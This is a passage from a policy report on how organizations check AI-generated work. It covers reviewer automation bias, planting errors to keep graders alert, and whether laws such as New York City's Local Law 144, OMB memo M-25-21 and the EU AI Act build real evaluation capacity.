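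Reading a letter differs from scanning an X-ray, though, because a grader who has to look up the deadline in the claimant's file can't pass the letter at a glance unless they skip that step. Some misses also come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that people search faster when targets are rare, and that they recover many of the misses if they can correct their last answer. The office can easily apply this by letting graders reopen letters they have already passed.

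An AI grader may have the same weakness. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers gave an AI reviewer a set of drafts, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. When they told it that only 3 percent did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft, although nine lookups were enough to catch every error. An office that uses an AI grader should keep reassuring figures, such as the 96 percent from the purchase test, out of the grader's instructions.

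### When an AI wrote the text

People also tend to trust a machine's answer even when errors are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

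*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources. But checking doesn't always catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the six tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 10 of 36 such defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They may have learned from those results or improved with practice.

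Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed a defect, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have caught few of the failures. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a grader who finds a bad letter may soon be no more alert than before.

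The design of the review form also affects how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people review figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong marked fewer figures. They missed more real errors but also objected to fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. Overall, reviewers caught 82 percent of errors in the digits but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the reporting rules, which is why the office needs caseworkers as graders.

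If a grader has to fill in five extra fields to report an error, being honest about it takes more work than passing the letter. The office could ask for the correct deadline on every letter, including those the grader passes. The two answers would then take similar effort, and graders would have to look up the deadline even to pass a letter. This suggestion is an inference from the experiment, and Beck and colleagues didn't test it.

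Giving reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw an AI-written explanation beside an AI's answer relied on the answer more and were worse at detecting errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display of the task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions helped users find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. Caseworkers should therefore grade a letter before they see the AI grader's assessment.

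### Tying checks to consequences

Organizations have tried several ways to make checking matter to the people who do it and to those who receive the results. The evidence that these methods work is uneven.

| Design | In the benefits office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | No new version goes live until it passes the office's own questions | In use at AI companies, but no comparison with organizations that lack one |
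| An owner who must answer | The letter team's manager replies to each finding in writing within two weeks | Testimony from clinics about named champions, but no test of required replies |
| Protected time | Grading hours count toward caseworkers' targets | Testimony that people without time don't evaluate |
| Credit for errors found | Appraisals mention the group's confirmed finds | Experiments with mixed results |
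| Planted errors with feedback | Graders learn when they miss a planted letter | Experiments, mostly with simple images |

A release gate automatically stops a release when the score is bad, so nobody needs the courage to stop it themselves. Canvas Medical used one for its note-writing agent. But a gate does nothing if the rules change in April but the software stays the same. It might also reassure people too much. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants that the automatic tests covered only basic functions, and participants still left 43 of 71 hidden defects in the work they handed over. Every participant had the tests, so the experiment can't show whether people would have checked more carefully without them.

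Naming an owner is useful mainly because that person has to respond to the findings. The manager could fix the problem, dispute the finding or accept the risk, giving a reason and a date, and unanswered findings would go to the director. In the cancer-screening program, one university refused to work with clinics that couldn't name a person to drive the effort. The interviewees ranked writing the work into standard operating procedures above every other factor. Written procedures protect the work when that person leaves. These are the views of people who run such programs, and nobody has compared clinics with and without an owner.

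People need time to evaluate, and many museum staff trained in evaluation never found any. Time alone doesn't seem to be enough. Participants in the programming study did spend longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they missed it), but part of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

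Rewards have had mixed results. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, though rarity still influenced them more than reward did. Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of their reviewers and saw no meaningful improvement. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best. Paying graders for each error they report would tempt them to object to harmless wording. The office could credit the whole group for the planted errors it catches and for other errors that a second caseworker confirms, so that a careful grader whose letters all happened to be correct would still share the credit.

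The best-supported way to keep people alert is to plant errors, which the office already needs to do to estimate what its graders miss. Airports use a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on students searching for a T among Ls. Planting extra targets helped the students find more of the real ones without raising more false alarms. In one experiment with two kinds of target, the detection rate rose from 68 to 76 percent.

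The benefit apparently came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item is associated with a stronger low-prevalence effect, probably because most of that feedback confirms that no target was present. The office should therefore tell graders about the planted letters but not confirm every correct pass.

It would probably also need to plant more letters. Becker and colleagues typically used one planted target for every three to five real items, whereas 50 planted letters a quarter is about one for every 23. Even the lower of those rates would require 78 planted letters a month, or six and a half more hours of grading. Having a second person read each letter is an alternative, but it would cost more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people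 read each scan.

The choice of planted errors matters as much as the number. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two targets but planted only one of them, people got no better at finding the other. If the office plants only wrong deadlines, its graders may get better at spotting those but no better at noticing when a letter leaves out the right to appeal. The coordinator should copy the mistakes that graders found last quarter, then add some that an upcoming rule change could cause, such as last year's income limit in a letter sent in April.

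## Do legal requirements build evaluation capacity?

A law can make an organization start checking its AI tools even when nobody inside wants to. The requirements vary. So far they have produced inventories, assessment forms and a few published audits, but there is much less evidence that they have led organizations to check their tools' real output regularly.

| Rule | What it asks for | When it applies |
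|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A bias audit of hiring tools every year | Since July 2023 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing before launch, then ongoing monitoring of high-impact federal AI | Since April 3, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Monitoring, human oversight and logs from organizations that use high-risk AI | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| US hospital accreditation guidance | Ongoing monitoring of AI tools, among other practices | Voluntary |

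### New York City's yearly audit

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 without breaking it, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

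*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits in the first six months.

These figures don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for instance by giving its score more weight than any other criterion, and each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. If 10 percent of the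 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 audits would mean that almost half of those employers complied. If 60 percent did, only 8 percent of those employers complied.

The same discretion probably affects which audits the public sees. Nearly all the posted reports gave ratios above 0.8. An employer with a worse result has a reason to keep it private, because publishing could invite a discrimination case that costs far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

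The city's enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller published an audit of it in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools as a test, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

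The law would still have limits if it were better enforced. A tool that changes a month after its audit can stay in use for another 11 months on the old result. The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, so a tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.

The law created a market for auditors. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the data behind the tools. An employer can therefore comply by buying a report every year while its own staff learn very little about how the tool fails.

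### Monitoring in US federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

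- test the tool before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool must review
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

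Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices or stop using the tool. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give reasons for the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

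OMB's monitoring requirement is much closer to ongoing verification than Local Law 144 is. Monitoring has to be able to detect changes to the tool, its data and how staff use it, which are the usual sources of drift. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model still has to test it, for example by querying it and examining the output. However, OMB sets no sample size, schedule or error threshold, and requires periodic human review only "where feasible".

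The definition also leaves out many tools that affect the public. If the benefits office were a federal agency, it could reasonably argue that caseworkers decide each claim and the AI tool only drafts the reply. On that reading, the tool wouldn't be high-impact, so the seven practices wouldn't apply to it, even if it produced 800 wrong letters a month.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyzed the inventories in which agencies list their AI uses. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 445 of them high-impact. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about managing risks. The inventories predate the April deadline, so they show how much work agencies had left but not how many missed it.

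The deadline did lead to changes. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

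Some agencies met the deadline partly by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may be right, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. Brookings also found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight others. Hardly any agency used a waiver. Like New York's employers, agencies largely decide for themselves which tools the rule covers, though they have to document and publish some of those decisions.

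The Agriculture Department's inspector general looked beyond the inventories and concluded that the department had put adopting AI ahead of cybersecurity and governance (USDA OIG, 2026). FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that the department also missed the April deadline, and that its list of about 84 AI uses relied on annual self-reporting, which the auditors warned can create "a false sense of security".

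GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service's inventory left out several AI tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. According to FedScoop, the VA's inspector general found that clinicians had received general AI chat tools without proper oversight, which limited the department's ability to monitor errors. The inspector general's study ended in February 2026, before the deadline. A separate VA pilot of a tool that drafts clinical notes appeared to have better safeguards.

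New York City's own use of AI has the same weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to disclose their tools and that some of its risk assessments are voluntary.

### Delayed duties in Europe and guidance for US hospitals

The EU AI Act places duties directly on deployers, the organizations that use AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers with reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties cover both halves of evaluation capacity because they require someone to look for problems and someone to be able to stop the tool.

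But deployers must base their monitoring on the instructions for use, which the provider writes, so weak instructions could lead to weak monitoring. Article 26 also lets deployers delete logs after six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires keeping them longer. If the benefits office learned in December that its letters had been wrong since April, it could already have deleted the logs from April and May.

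These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. So there is no evidence yet on whether Article 26 improves checking.

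The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Organizations had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must only take measures to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU argued that the stricter duty burdened small companies in particular. An office could probably comply by sending its staff a link to an online course.

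In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on responsible AI use. Its seven elements include ongoing quality monitoring, governance, assessment of risk and bias, training, and confidential reporting of safety events. The Joint Commission has considerable influence because hospitals can use its accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. But the guidance was voluntary when it came out, so a hospital could ignore it and stay accredited. The hospital survey's figures on checking date from 2024, so they can't show whether the guidance has made a difference.

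### Why compliance records may not show performance

Even if every organization kept the records these rules require, a regulator might not be able to use them to find out which tools work best. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that records kept for monitoring or compliance often can't support such comparisons.

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. A company that tested on empty suburban roads could report fewer disengagements per mile than one that tested in a busy city center, even if its cars drove worse. Federal crash reports don't include the number of miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes. Companies also differ in how much they know about their own crashes, and several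 reports can describe the same crash.

Lin and colleagues sort these problems into types of mismatch between the data and the claim. The recorded event may not represent the ability in question, the data may lack a denominator, the conditions may differ, or the organizations may record events differently. They propose an "evaluation contract" that settles these points before anyone draws a comparison. Evaluators would start with the claim they want to make, work out what evidence it needs, and arrange to collect it before the system goes into use, since the evidence may be impossible to recover afterwards. Their position paper presents no new data, and they acknowledge that the contract needs testing in other fields.

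The argument also applies to benefits offices. Suppose a ministry requires every office to report errors in its letters. One office grades a random 390 letters a month and reports 12 errors. A second office of the same size grades none and reports the 3 errors it learned about from complaints. The second office appears to make a quarter as many errors, although nobody knows its error rate. If the ministry ranked offices by reported errors, the first could improve its position by grading fewer letters.

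Adding a denominator would help. The first office's result is 12 out of 390, or 3.1 percent, and the second has no result. But if the second office started grading only its simplest letters and found 4 errors in 390, the two rates wouldn't be comparable. The ministry would also need to specify how offices draw the sample and what counts as an error.

The same caution applies to official records of AI tools. A completed monitoring field in a federal inventory shows that somebody described a procedure, but not that anyone followed it or that the tool works. New York's impact ratios show how often a tool selected each group, but employers' discretion makes it impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination.

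### Demand for evaluation or demand for documents

Supporters of mandates can argue that organizations rarely start evaluating without outside pressure. Some Canadian programs received their first evaluation only because of the government's coverage rule. Several U.S. federal agencies also acted because of M-25-21 or the similar Biden-era memo it replaced. FedScoop reports that Labor created an impact assessment form, Homeland Security a risk management framework, and Energy a working group on high-impact AI. Requirements also give auditors something to check. The Agriculture Department's inspector general could name specific requirements that the department had missed, which would have been harder if good practice had only been recommended.

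Critics can argue that organizations learn to satisfy whoever inspects them, and that documents are easier to inspect than practice. For two years New York City mostly reviewed what employers had posted, and found almost nothing wrong. NASA told a reporter that its guardrails were in place while its own inventory listed unfinished work. Documentation also takes less staff time than checking. Brookings found that since the start of 2025 the federal government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, while reported AI uses grew by 69 percent in a year. The Evidence Act required evaluation plans without protecting the money to carry them out.

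Both sides have evidence, but none of it compares similar organizations with and without a mandate. The evidence so far fits a narrower conclusion, that mandates produce whatever somebody inspects. An organization that has to fill in a form about monitoring will do so, but whether it also monitors depends on its managers. The documents can still be useful if they record the right things. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, advice from a privacy professionals' association, points out that an organizational chart doesn't prove oversight and lists better evidence, including a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An office that could produce all of that would already have much of what it needs to act on its findings.

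A ministry that wanted offices to check their letters as well as produce documents could ask each benefits office for a short monthly return: how many letters it graded, how it chose them, how many were wrong and what it did about them. It would penalize offices for failing to check but not for finding errors, since punishing bad results discourages people from reporting them. It would then have someone from outside regrade a random sample of the letters the office had passed, much as the Comptroller's staff reviewed the city's 32 cases again. If 5 percent of the passed letters were wrong, regrading 60 of them would reveal at least one error about 95 percent of the time. At five minutes a letter, that would take five hours per office.
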